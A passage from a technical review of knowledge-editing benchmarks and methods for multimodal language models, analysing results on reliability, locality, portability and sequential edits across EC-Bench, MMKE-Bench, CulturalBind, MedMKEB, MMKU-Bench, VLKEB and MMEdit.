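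*Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a test close to the missing control, called stability. One edit makes a model answer "William Gibson" when it is shown the cover of John Fowles's *The French Lieutenant's Woman* and asked for the book's author. The stability test asks the same question about another book, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird*. LLaVA-1.5 gave the right answer for only 14.4 per cent of the other subjects after MEND edits of this kind, and for 6.5 per cent after language-side fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues report that edited models often give the edited answer instead. The match with EC-Bench is not exact, because these edits change a fact about the pictured subject rather than its identity. But the result agrees with the transient blindness that Han and colleagues found, in which MEND-edited models gave the edit's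 target answer to the edited question whatever the picture.

EC-Bench's results also show that an edit can succeed without a false link between names. Fine-tuning the vision side doesn't change the language model, so it can't create such a link. Yet on MiniGPT-4 it succeeds on every edited input. The old binding falls only from 73.0 to 65.5, and the new one barely changes. The altered vectors evidently make the model give the new name when asked who is in the picture, but don't change most of its other answers about the picture.

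None of this rules out the false link. By the last layers, the model may represent a picture of Webb and the name "Webb" similarly, so an edit that changes one into "Joseph Cotten" would also change the other. Both explanations predict MEND's results, in which the old binding is unchanged, the new one shows no gain, and the text answer is wrong. EC-Bench shows that text answers about the old entity go wrong, but the reason will remain unclear until someone asks the edited model about a third name.

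### Editing earlier layers

Wu and colleagues base their proposed remedy on a common account of how language models recall facts. The shallow layers combine scattered tokens, including those from a picture, into a representation of one entity. The middle layers add facts about that entity, and the deep layers extract the fact needed to answer the question. An edit made before the entity representation is complete should therefore affect the binding, while a later edit should disturb the relations.

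To test this, they fine-tuned LLaVA at different depths. Confusion stayed near the unedited level in the first few layers, rose quickly through the middle ones and approached 100 per cent in the deepest. They then compared locations for fine-tuning and MEND on two models, numbering the layers from 0 to 31:

| Model, method and layers edited | Reliability | Confusion | Old binding | New binding | Image locality |
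|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, fine-tuning, 31 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuning, 5 | 99.5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA, MEND, 29–31 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 86.8 |
| LLaVA, MEND, 15–17 | 98.6 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 | 97.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning, 31 | 100.0 | 69.7 | 51.0 | 38.9 | 47.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning, 10 | 82.2 | 42.3 | 76.2 | 46.3 | 60.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, MEND, 29–31 | 99.4 | 94.2 | 76.9 | 37.6 | 85.5 |
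| MiniGPT-4, MEND, 1–3 | 87.2 | 42.9 | 72.0 | 42.0 | 76.9 |

Editing earlier layers causes much less confusion in all four comparisons. On LLaVA, reliability barely drops, and fine-tuning layer 5 also raises the new-binding score by 20 points. On MiniGPT-4, reliability drops by 12 to 18 points, so part of the reduction in confusion may come from failed edits.

Moving the edit earlier does little to weaken the old binding. Its score changes by less than five points in three of the comparisons, and for fine-tuning on MiniGPT-4 it rises from 51.0 to 76.2, slightly above the unedited model's 73.0. Wu and colleagues call layers 15 to 17 of LLaVA shallow, although they lie in the middle of the network. Using MEND at these layers leaves the old binding at 92.6 while confusion falls by 37 points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model recognises the old person and then follows a false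 link to the new name. The edits still succeed 98.6 per cent of the time and the model still seems to recognise the old person, but in many cases the link no longer shows up in text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on the two bindings are smaller than those on confusion.

*Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* analysed another editing method on LLaVA-1.5 and found that responses to an edit are strongest in the deeper language layers, where the responses for the picture and for the answer also become more synchronised. This doesn't show that deep layers are the best place to edit, because an edit made early can have its largest effect later. The analysis included only edits that had succeeded on the original input. Of these, 62.2 per cent generalised properly, 28.6 per cent failed on a rephrased question or another image, 7.2 per cent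 changed unrelated answers, and 2.0 per cent did both.

### From text to pictures

Most of the edits so far have come with a picture. Fang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an edit made in text also changes answers to questions about pictures. This would be useful because facts are much easier to collect as text. They call this transitivity, and their benchmark, TMKE, has 2,352 training and 1,324 test examples. In one example, a text edit tells the model that William Gibson wrote *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, and the test shows the book's cover and asks who wrote the book in the image. A transitive edit thus changes the relation between two entities and relies on the model's existing link between the image and the entity it shows.

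In these results for LLaVA-1.5, the first three columns show success on the edited fact, and the last shows stability on picture questions after an edit in text.

| Method | Edit and test in text | Edit in text, test with picture | Edit and test with picture | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 30.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 97.8 | 46.1 |
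| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 14.4 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | not tested | 57.9 |

Edits made with fine-tuning and IKE seem to transfer perfectly, but the stability scores suggest that the model often outputs "William Gibson" for other books too. ROME does the least harm to other answers, but less than a third of its edits transfer. Fang and colleagues give no scores for the unedited models, so some of the instability may predate the edits, and some transfers may fail because the model never recognised the cover.

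*Supplementary Material for Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for the other models. ROME's success rate with pictures is 27.0 per cent on BLIP2-OPT and 29.8 per cent on MiniGPT-4. For edits made with pictures, fine-tuning's portability, locality and stability scores are the same on both models, which looks like a copying error.

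To explain ROME's failures, Fang and colleagues looked for the units in the network that contribute most to an answer. They raised each unit's activation from zero to its actual value in ten steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. Let $N_{SO}$ be the important units for the text question about the book's author, and $N_{IO}$ those for the same question about the cover. The overlap is

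$$M_1 = \frac{|N_{SO} \cap N_{IO}|}{|N_{IO}|}.$$

When this overlap was at least 0.15, ROME's edits carried over to the picture question 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent when it was at most 0.05. A text edit therefore seems to carry over when the model uses the same parts of the network to answer both questions. But the fine-tuning measurements come from edited models, and if the ROME measurements do too, successful transfer could have caused some of the overlap.

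*Too Late to Recall* suggests why the overlap is often small. ROME changes a layer where the model looks up facts about a name in the text. If the prompt shows the book instead of naming it, the model may identify the book only after that layer, in which case it never uses the edited fact.

MC-MKE reports one of the better cases of transfer from text. With IKE, InstructBLIP learned 81.06 per cent of the textual facts and produced 73.73 per cent of them when given the picture, while 94.18 per cent of its answers to unrelated items were right. But the unrelated items always use a different relation, so MC-MKE doesn't test whether a model that has learned the answer "Sanskrit" for one book outputs it for every book.

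Transfer is harder still when the model must draw the picture. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests three unified models, which generate both text and images. For example, after an edit that makes a model say apples are blue, it checks whether the model draws a blue apple when the prompt mentions no colour. In the best combination of model and method, text success was 76.3 per cent, counting only the first token, but only 18.5 per cent of the images showed the edited fact, as judged by another model. Having the edited model write out relevant knowledge before drawing raised the image score from 9.7 to 28.3 per cent on Ovis-U1, but by less than one percentage point on BLIP3o-4B, which had the best direct score. Some of the remaining failures are hard to attribute to the edit, because a picture can rarely show certain facts, such as who created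 something.

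## Editing concepts, actions, personal and specialist knowledge

Nearly all the edits so far give one picture a new name or one question a new answer. A developer may want to make broader changes, such as to all of a model's output about a footballer, its interpretation of a referee's signal, or its information about a user's dog. *MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for edits of this kind. Later benchmarks cover cultural concepts, medical images and facts that change over time.

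### Descriptions in place of triples

An edit in MMKE-Bench is a pair $k_e = (i_e, d_e)$, where $i_e$ is an image and $d_e$ a short description in ordinary prose, so one edit can contain several facts. There are three types:

- An entity edit gives a person or thing the picture of another and rewrites some of the facts about it. Zlatan Ibrahimović gets a photograph of Wayne Rooney, along with a false nationality and club.
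- A semantic edit does the same to a gesture, action, road sign, texture or art style. The signal for offside gets a picture of the signal for a substitution, and the kick-off moves from the place of the foul to the penalty spot.
- A user-specific edit adds something about an imaginary user, such as a toy they own or the university where they studied. The model has no earlier answer to overwrite, so this type needs no false version.

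A language model wrote the false descriptions, with instructions to change at least four names and keep the result consistent. In the prompt's worked example, Microsoft moves to Chicago and acquires Linux, the Chrome browser and the iPhone.

The benchmark has 2,940 edits and 8,363 images:

| Type | Training edits | Test edits | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 636 | 955 | 3,534 |
| Semantic | 214 | 293 | 3,201 |
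| User-specific | 331 | 511 | 1,628 |

Each edit is a description rather than a question, so the tester cannot test reliability by repeating the edited input. Du and colleagues instead ask two questions about one of the changed details, one in text alone and one through the picture, using a phrase like "the person in the image". To test image generality, they repeat the second question with a different picture. They drop text generality because of the free-form format and do not explain further, but there is no single edited question to reword, and the reliability questions already differ from the text of the edit. The reliability test in MMKE-Bench is therefore harder than the one in VLKEB, although both have the same name.

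### Results by method and type of edit

These are the results for single edits to LLaVA-1.5. The first three columns give text reliability, image reliability and portability, and the last gives image locality averaged over the three types.

| Method | Entity | Semantic | User-specific | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | 53.89 / 49.54 / 41.23 | 49.18 / 48.28 / 14.48 | 58.18 / 47.80 / 13.11 | 18.03 |
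| Fine-tuning, vision side | 35.72 / 38.65 / 37.62 | 28.92 / 51.41 / 27.84 | 42.40 / 40.21 / 23.35 | 10.49 |
| KE | 46.45 / 46.19 / 48.77 | 47.82 / 38.78 / 24.07 | 54.85 / 48.65 / 23.67 | 12.49 |
| IKE | 63.49 / 59.98 / 51.30 | 63.54 / 61.92 / 26.08 | 75.65 / 62.73 / 22.87 | 18.60 |
| SERAC | 35.70 / 35.02 / 40.24 | 29.01 / 29.97 / 20.73 | 42.24 / 36.29 / 13.63 | 99.68 |
| MEND | 51.30 / 47.21 / 41.83 | 41.21 / 46.64 / 23.29 | 50.92 / 45.14 / 14.49 | 81.20 |

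Reliability is far below the 97 to 100 that most methods reach on VLKEB. The mismatch between the edit and the test question probably explains much of the difference, because fine-tuning on the test question itself would almost certainly bring reliability close to 100 again.

Du and colleagues score by token accuracy, which they say follows the previous benchmark, and they ran their experiments with VLKEB's code. This is further evidence that VLKEB's published scores include credit for single tokens.

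They report no scores for the unedited models, but some can be worked out from the table. Vision-side fine-tuning leaves text-only answers unchanged, so its text reliability must be the unedited model's score. For LLaVA, that score is 35.72 on entities, 28.92 on semantic knowledge and 42.40 on user-specific knowledge. Unedited LLaVA therefore gets 42.40% of the tokens right in answers about the life of a user it has no information on, so a large part of every user-specific score for LLaVA comes from guessing, from clues in the question or from partial credit.

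SERAC's text reliability is almost identical to these baselines, so its edits evidently have no effect on the text questions, presumably because its classifier does not match a short question to a stored description. Its image locality is above 99 on all three models here but was below 5 on VLKEB, although the questions come from VLKEB. Du and colleagues suggest that good retrieval may be responsible. A simpler explanation is that, as with the text questions, SERAC almost never retrieves anything, so the original model answers.

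IKE has the best text reliability for every type of knowledge and every model. It beats the unedited LLaVA by 28 points on entities, 35 on semantic knowledge and 33 on user-specific knowledge.

These gains do not consistently fit Du and colleagues' conclusion that semantic and user-specific knowledge is harder to edit. They fit it on BLIP-2, the smallest model, where IKE gains 21 points on entities, 17 on semantic knowledge and only 6 on user-specific knowledge. On MiniGPT-4 the order is reversed, with gains of 25, 31 and 40 points. The baseline scores also weaken their claim that newer models are better at producing edited knowledge. LLaVA's text reliability on entities is 22 points higher than BLIP-2's with IKE, but it was already 15 points higher before any edit.

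Vision-side fine-tuning does better on semantic edits than on the other two types. If SERAC's image reliability is roughly the unedited score, vision-side fine-tuning adds 17 to 21 points on semantic edits, depending on the model, but only 3 to 7 on the others. Du and colleagues do not discuss this difference. On LLaVA, the score for semantic edits falls from 51.41 to 40.72 with a second picture of the same gesture or action, so some of the gain depends on the particular picture.

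Otherwise, image generality is usually within about a point or two of image reliability, as it was on VLKEB. This small gap is weak evidence that the edits generalize, because SERAC's two scores are also nearly equal even though its edits do almost nothing.

### Two different tests of portability

Du and colleagues test portability differently for entities than for everything else. For entities, the question combines the edited fact with another fact. For example, if the edit changes who designed the Eiffel Tower, the question asks what year the tower's builder was born. They call this text portability, but vision-side fine-tuning changes the scores, so the models seem to have received a picture as well.

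Semantic and user-specific edits are tested by joining the picture to another of the same type and asking about a visible difference. In one example, the pictures show two assistant referees, one signalling offside and the other a corner kick, and the question is what colour top the one signalling offside is wearing. This is a good way to test whether the model links the name to the gesture, because the colour is not part of the edit and the model cannot answer correctly by repeating the edit target.

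A model that could read both colours but chose a referee at random would be right about half the time. No score for these two types exceeds 28, and BLIP-2's are between 3 and 11. The models must often fail for some other reason, such as difficulty with joined pictures, so the low scores are a poor measure of how well they learned the gestures. The tasks are also so different that the drop from entity portability to the other two types doesn't show that those types are harder.

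On entities, the portability results mostly agree with VLKEB's. On LLaVA, with SERAC's 40.24 as an approximate baseline, MEND and language-side fine-tuning add less than 2 points, while KE adds about 9 and IKE 11. KE has the best portability in seven of the nine combinations of model and type. MEND and fine-tuning gain very little even though they change the weights, which counts against Du and colleagues' conclusion that weight-changing methods are better at applying an edit.

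### A series of edits on MMKE-Bench

For sequential editing, Du and colleagues apply a series of edits to one model and then test the first of them. They call the length of the series the gap. These results are for semantic edits to LLaVA, with text reliability, image reliability and image locality in each cell:

| Method | One edit | Gap of 10 | Gap of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | 49.00 / 49.44 / 16.14 | 41.51 / 45.09 / 7.02 | 33.67 / 38.27 / 5.58 |
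| Fine-tuning, vision side | 27.83 / 44.50 / 19.41 | 27.83 / 29.79 / 1.38 | 27.83 / 27.31 / 0.94 |
| SERAC | 27.83 / 41.09 / 34.53 | 27.88 / 29.93 / 13.52 | 27.92 / 28.20 / 13.32 |

The text score here is 27.83 before editing. Language-side fine-tuning initially raises it by 21 points, but the gain shrinks to 6 points after a series of 80 edits. Vision-side fine-tuning loses most of its gain within ten edits.

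Du and colleagues report that SERAC keeps its edits because it stores them in a separate memory. Its text scores are steady, but only because they never rise above the baseline. Its image reliability in this series starts at 41.09, compared with 29.97 in the table of single edits, and drops to 29.71 at a gap of three. Perhaps the classifier applied edits to picture questions this time, but began to retrieve the wrong one once the memory held several.

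For user-specific edits, the length of the series depends on the number of users, each with up to nine items. Language-side fine-tuning on BLIP-2 has an image reliability of 27.61 after a single edit, 17.80 after one user's items and 14.20 after five users' items. The last score is close to the 14.37 of SERAC, which again seems to have no effect, so by then the first user's edit has left no visible trace. An assistant serving even a few people from one set of weights could not rely on this method.

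### Concepts a model can describe but not recognise

MMKE-Bench tests edits only on small models from 2023, and two of its three edit types teach false facts. Nikandrou and colleagues tested newer models on true facts. Their benchmark, CulturalBind, has 3,216 images of 1,090 dishes, instruments, animals, festivals and other cultural concepts from 14 regions. Unlike an entity, a concept has many instances, so two photographs of a nadaswaram usually show different instruments.

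Before editing, they compared what models know about these concepts when prompted with text and when prompted with a picture. In the table, "description" means explaining a concept from its name, and "recognition" means naming it from a picture. The middle columns give scores on factual questions that either name the concept or show it. Another language model graded the answers.

| Model | Description | Facts, from name | Facts, from picture | Recognition |
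|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 (4B) | 35.7 | 24.8 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| InternVL3.5 (38B) | 60.9 | 38.9 | 20.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-VL (4B) | 56.2 | 32.4 | 23.9 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 77.4 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 54.2 | 31.1 | 21.2 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 82.8 | 52.2 | 33.7 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 67.7 | 40.2 | 44.6 |

Larger models describe many more concepts but recognise only somewhat more. The largest Qwen3-VL model scores 21 points higher than the smallest on description, but less than 2 points higher on recognition.

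Recognition is more demanding than description, though. It requires a specific name, while the grader accepts any description that captures the key definition, even with minor errors. People, too, can often explain a word they would not have come up with themselves.

The factual questions make a fairer comparison. As a control, Nikandrou and colleagues added the picture to questions that name the concept, which raised the scores of three models by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The picture therefore does not distract the models, and they lose points without the name because they do not recognise what the picture shows. GPT-5.2 has the largest gap, but this may be partly because the benchmark leaves out questions that GPT-5.2 could guess without the picture.

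They conclude that text knowledge and visual recognition are largely decoupled, since the correlation between them is only 0.16 to 0.37. That seems too strong, because the smallest Qwen3-VL recognised 42.4 per cent of the concepts it could describe but only 15.9 per cent of those it could not. The correlation is also bound to be low for a model like GPT-5.2, which can describe nine concepts in ten and so leaves few it cannot describe for comparison.

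### Teaching a model to recognise a concept

Each CulturalBind edit corrects a model's own failure to recognise a concept. Besides methods that have already appeared, Nikandrou and colleagues tested DPO, a form of training that raises the probability of the right answer relative to the model's old mistake. They also tested WISE with two kinds of routing. One version learned from text examples when to use its edited weights, and the other from examples with images. These are the results for single edits to Qwen3-VL (8B), with the text score before the slash and the image score after it:

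| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 98.7 | 79.8 / 22.6 | 93.6 / 78.2 | 21.3 / 20.6 |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 100.0 | 84.5 / 70.3 | 79.8 / 84.4 | 19.2 / 15.6 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 84.7 / 70.1 | 79.1 / 83.9 | 19.1 / 15.4 |
| IKE | 96.8 | 96.4 / 96.4 | 31.6 / 29.9 | 20.7 / 23.2 |
| MEND | 93.1 | 89.2 / 85.9 | 89.6 / 80.8 | 17.8 / 13.8 |
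| GRACE | 100.0 | 2.0 / 6.4 | 93.6 / 99.2 | 21.3 / 17.0 |
| WISE, text routing | 100.0 | 97.0 / 96.1 | 93.5 / 57.4 | 17.3 / 14.2 |
| WISE, image routing | 86.6 | 86.5 / 78.2 | 93.6 / 79.8 | 19.3 / 15.2 |

Reliability is as high as it usually is for entity edits, and IKE again changes many unrelated answers. MEND is again among the better methods at editing successfully without changing other answers.

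Fine-tuning has much lower image generality here than on VLKEB. On VLKEB, vision-side fine-tuning scored 97 or more on second photographs whenever it changed only the connecting module. Here, changing the same module succeeds on 22.6 per cent of second photographs, with similar results for the other two models (25.1 and 22.5). The score for fine-tuning the last language layer also drops, to 70.3. A photograph of a different nadaswaram seems to be a much harder test than another photograph of the same city, as the lower similarity between the paired pictures would suggest. The models and training settings also differ, so the kind of knowledge may not account for the whole drop.

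GRACE is an extreme case because it uses a stored edit only when the network's internal state is very close to its state during the edit. Almost any change to the question or picture therefore prevents the edit from working. GRACE would still look nearly perfect on a test that measured only reliability and locality.

Vision-side fine-tuning does not change text answers, so its text portability score of 21.3 must also be the unedited model's score. No method in the table exceeds that baseline, and the largest improvement on the other two models is 0.1 points. Learning to name a nadaswaram from a photograph therefore does little or nothing to help these models recall its appearance in text.

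For image portability, Nikandrou and colleagues count how many answers an edit corrected and how many it made wrong, which VLKEB does not report. In a random sample of outputs from Qwen3-VL (8B), 35 answers went from wrong to right, 21 went from right to wrong and 366 stayed the same. For the smaller Qwen3-VL, 23 went from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. A net gain near zero therefore mostly means that the edit did not change these answers, which may well also explain VLKEB's similar scores for MEND.

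One possible cause is the timing problem described in *Too Late to Recall*. Most of the methods edit the second half of the language model, where a corrected identity may come too late for the layers that recall facts. Vision-side fine-tuning acts earlier, but its image portability is only 2 to 5 points higher than that of last-layer fine-tuning on the three models. IKE does best on all three, with 28.1 on Gemma 3, and it also leads on most of VLKEB's models.

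Nikandrou and colleagues also applied up to 250 edits in sequence, without IKE and MEND, in five random orders. All methods had declined sharply by 50 edits. They then compared the earliest quarter of the edits with the latest quarter in the final version of Qwen3-VL (4B):

| Method | Reliability, earliest quarter | Reliability, latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 8.8 | 53.6 |
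| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 19.2 | 54.4 |
| DPO | 16.8 | 56.8 |
| WISE, text routing | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| WISE, image routing | 29.6 | 31.2 |

The first three methods forget old edits, while WISE does about equally badly on old and new ones, which suggests that its edits interfere with one another. The table does not quite fit another reported finding, that last-layer fine-tuning and DPO fall almost to zero at 250 edits on this model. If the latest quarter of the edits scores 54.4, average reliability over all edits must be at least 13.6.

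### Medical images

*MedMKEB* applies the VLKEB design to medicine, with 6,987 questions and 13,060 images from an existing collection that includes X-rays and pathology slides. In one example, the model must learn to identify a pulmonary nodule on an X-ray as a pleural effusion. The false target is the other answer option most similar to the correct one. The image generality test uses another image of the same condition, so these are concept edits, although they follow VLKEB's format.

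The results on general models are much like those for entities. BLIP2-OPT, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA reach a reliability above 97 with every method except IKE on BLIP2-OPT (59.12). KE has the best portability on all three models, as it does in most of MMKE-Bench.

Results on the medical models are less predictable. SERAC's reliability on them ranges from 36 to 63. IKE falls to 7.86 on LLaVA-Med, and the benchmark paper attributes this to medical training weakening the model's ability to learn from its prompt. But IKE succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time on the other two medical models, Biomed-Qwen2-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, so medical training doesn't always have this effect.

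Unlike CulturalBind, MedMKEB reports almost perfect image generality for vision-side fine-tuning on general models, with scores from 97.02 to 99.98, but image locality for the same edits is only 5 to 18. The edit probably affects most medical pictures, including the second picture of the condition used to test generality, so the high generality score does not necessarily mean that the model has learned to recognise that condition.

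MedMKEB adds a fifth criterion, robustness, with 721 questions. A language model rewrote the edited questions to include distractions such as false claims of authority, misleading context and irrelevant clinical details, and the edited model should still give the edit target. Language-side fine-tuning scores 90 or more on all six models. However, as with generality, a model that gave the target to every question would score perfectly. On LLaVA-Med, language-side fine-tuning scores 90.8 for robustness but leaves only 3.36 per cent of the answers about unrelated images unchanged, which would be dangerous in a clinical setting.

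### Updating old facts and adding new ones

CulturalBind and the user-specific part of MMKE-Bench add knowledge, while most other benchmarks overwrite it. *MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly compares adding with overwriting. About half of its 25,792 items are questions that InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly, with the correct answers replaced by false ones. The rest concern facts that appeared in Wikipedia between February and November 2025, after both models' release. Each test pairs a reworded question with a second picture, a combination that MMEdit and VLKEB leave out. An answer counts as right if it contains the target.

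| InternVL2.5-8B | Updated: new answer | Updated: old answer | Unknown: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | not reported | 100 | 5.03 |
| Correct fact in the prompt | 67.02 | 6.50 | 76.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 35.19 | 5.53 | 17.44 |
| GRACE | 0.61 | 30.18 | 0.28 |
| WISE | 6.06 | 39.45 | 6.54 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that editing methods cannot cope with a long stream of updates. This is a plausible explanation for WISE's failure, because WISE generalised well after single edits on CulturalBind. GRACE, however, fails on new wordings and new pictures even after one edit, so the length of the stream need not explain its failure.

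After WISE and GRACE edits, the model also stops giving the old answer much more often than it starts giving the new one. At least 54 per cent of replies after WISE edits and at least 69 per cent after GRACE edits contain neither answer. Some of this loss may come from the new wording and pictures, because the unedited model's 100 per cent seems to reflect how Fu and colleagues chose the questions.

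Whether models update old facts more easily than they learn new ones depends on the measure. Full fine-tuning produces the right answer twice as often for updated facts as for unknown ones, but word overlap with the target (F1) is higher for unknown facts, at 14.38 versus 11.16. With the correct fact in the prompt, the models do better on unknown facts by either measure, perhaps because they have no older answer that conflicts with it. The two sets also differ in subject, with many plants and birds among the updated facts and many celebrities among the unknown ones.

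Fu and colleagues then gave the models 11 general tests of abilities such as reading text in images and mathematics. Full fine-tuning on updated facts lowered InternVL2.5's score on one of them, MME, from 1,688 to 499, and fine-tuning on unknown facts lowered it to 1,091. With WISE, the score stayed at about 1,672 in both cases. Such a test measures something like locality on a much larger scale. WISE does very well on it, but the model learned only about 6 per cent of the updated facts with this method.

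## Many edits in one model

Most of the scores so far come from testing a model with one edit, which the tester undoes before making the next. A developer correcting a working model would keep each correction and add more. Sequential editing tests this, and the results are much worse. On MMKE-Bench, for example, vision-side fine-tuning lost most of its gain within ten edits.

### Testing an edit after later ones

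Huang and colleagues use the same kind of test as MMKE-Bench, asking about an edit after 10, 20, 50 or 100 further edits.

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, instead make 10 or 20 edits in a row and test the model after the last one. The average therefore mixes old edits with recent ones. If all edits count equally, each edit is followed by an average of 4.5 others in a series of 10 and 9.5 in a series of 20, so even the longer series is a milder test than VLKEB's smallest gap.

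Huang and colleagues leave IKE and KE out of their sequential test because, they say, both need the edit as part of the input at test time, which is not feasible in practice. This is right for IKE, whose prompt has to contain the relevant fact. Somebody must already know which of the hundred edits a question concerns, and the other 99 then make no difference. Pan and colleagues also exclude IKE, calling a sequential test of it meaningless. The argument is weaker for KE, which uses a description of the edit only to compute a weight change. The new weights then work without the description, and Pan and colleagues do test KE in sequence.

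### VLKEB's results

Huang and colleagues published these results in 2024. They tested the same five small models from 2023 as in their other tests. Each cell gives the scores with no gap and with gaps of 10 and 100. The scores with no gap come from this experiment and differ somewhat from the single-edit scores given earlier.

| Method and score | BLIP2-OPT | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 |
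|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side, reliability | 99.95 / 57.52 / 47.18 | 100.0 / 74.52 / 62.75 | 99.85 / 88.58 / 72.27 | 96.26 / 61.50 / 49.06 | 99.59 / 44.57 / 46.96 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side, reliability | 99.53 / 27.99 / 30.80 | 99.77 / 45.47 / 40.12 | 100.0 / 95.55 / 69.58 | 100.0 / 39.04 / 33.17 | 99.97 / 40.43 / 35.09 |
| SERAC, reliability | 90.42 / 90.30 / 90.54 | 96.24 / 96.12 / 95.52 | 98.56 / 98.56 / 98.56 | 96.45 / 92.83 / 92.73 | 98.89 / 91.98 / 87.68 |
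| SERAC, text generality | 89.23 / 41.34 / 35.43 | 95.30 / 58.38 / 54.72 | 97.46 / 74.64 / 70.32 | 93.75 / 43.10 / 40.04 | 97.76 / 73.58 / 62.76 |

Fine-tuned models forget earlier edits because each edit trains the same layer on one new example, and the loss function doesn't include earlier examples. Later updates therefore overwrite the weights that earlier ones set. On four of the five models, most of the forgetting happens within the first ten edits. LLaVA forgets more slowly, perhaps because Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it for only ten steps per edit, the fewest of any model.

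The low scores probably overstate how much the models remember, since even unedited LLaVA scored 32.4 for reliability in Wu and colleagues' tests. The score for vision-side fine-tuning on BLIP2-OPT stays between 28 and 31 as the gap grows from 10 to 100, so the model seems to have already forgotten the edits by a gap of 10.

Fine-tuning also does more damage to other answers as edits accumulate. With language-side fine-tuning on BLIP2-OPT, text locality falls from 72.20 with no gap to 18.49 at a gap of 100, and image locality falls from 20.18 to 1.17. Portability drops most on mPLUG-Owl2, where vision-side fine-tuning had given the best single-edit result of any method. That method's portability falls from 74.06 to 14.39 at a gap of 10, below the unedited model's 44.25.

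SERAC keeps its stored edits but retrieves the wrong one. In the reliability test, its classifier still finds an exact match. A reworded question has no exact match, and after ten edits the memory holds several similar questions, such as which city or which actor a picture shows. Because the classifier uses only the text, it may well pick an edit about another photograph.

Some of VLKEB's edits share a question. "Who is the actor featured in this image?" is used both for the edit with the target Andre Braugher and for the one that relabels Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten. No text-only classifier could tell these two edits apart. SERAC's reliability on LLaVA doesn't change over a run of 100 edits, so either such clashes must be rare within the run or the software must happen to select the older edit. A memory with thousands of edits would contain many more such clashes.

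### Why MEND collapses

MEND has no scores in VLKEB's sequential test because the edited models stopped producing usable output. Their logits became NaN ("not a number") after 50 edits on BLIP2-OPT, about 14 on MiniGPT-4 and about 20 on LLaVA. Huang and colleagues explain that MEND learns to compute weight changes for the original model. Each edit moves the weights further from that model, so MEND's changes become less accurate and the errors build up until the model fails.

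Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, used MEND to make ten caption edits in a row to BLIP2-OPT and compared which weights each edit changed most. The early edits changed different weights, but the later ones kept changing the same small set, which Li and colleagues call an "edit core". The later edits mostly pushed these weights in the same direction, so the changes added up instead of cancelling out. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, since repeated pushes in one direction would quickly carry the weights away from their starting point. Ten edits to one model are a small sample, though.

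On MMEdit, Li and colleagues also found that after 100 edits to questions, MEND's reliability was 1.00 on BLIP2-OPT and 1.09 on LLaVA. LLaVA also got almost nothing right on general tests of detecting and counting objects in pictures.

### Milder results on MMEdit

Pan and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4 on MMEdit, where the same methods' scores decline much less. Each cell gives the scores for questions after 1, 10 and 20 edits. UniKE, their own method, adds neurons to the last four layers of the language model and uses stored examples to steer its attention.

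| Method | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 70.1 / 67.8 / 64.9 | 65.7 / 62.4 / 59.6 | 63.9 / 58.3 / 57.9 | 65.8 / 62.3 / 61.7 |
| KE | 91.8 / 83.2 / 79.8 | 89.0 / 82.1 / 74.3 | 60.8 / 57.9 / 55.7 | 67.8 / 64.3 / 60.1 |
| MEND | 98.8 / 90.6 / 85.1 | 98.6 / 86.3 / 80.4 | 82.2 / 79.5 / 75.7 | 81.1 / 76.1 / 73.9 |
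| SERAC | 87.7 / 87.4 / 87.1 | 87.6 / 84.4 / 83.0 | 85.9 / 82.7 / 81.0 | 14.2 / 12.5 / 10.7 |
| UniKE | 98.0 / 91.5 / 88.9 | 97.4 / 87.1 / 83.4 | 92.8 / 85.4 / 81.2 | 88.8 / 83.1 / 79.6 |

MEND still works after 20 edits in MMEdit but broke the same model after about 14 in VLKEB, so when it fails depends on the edits or the settings. SERAC's text generality on MiniGPT-4 drops by 3 points after ten edits, compared with 37 in VLKEB. The averaging explains part of this difference, but the questions probably matter more. MMEdit's questions are about things like fruit on a plate or a tree in front of a building, and a reworded question about fruit is easy to match to the right edit.

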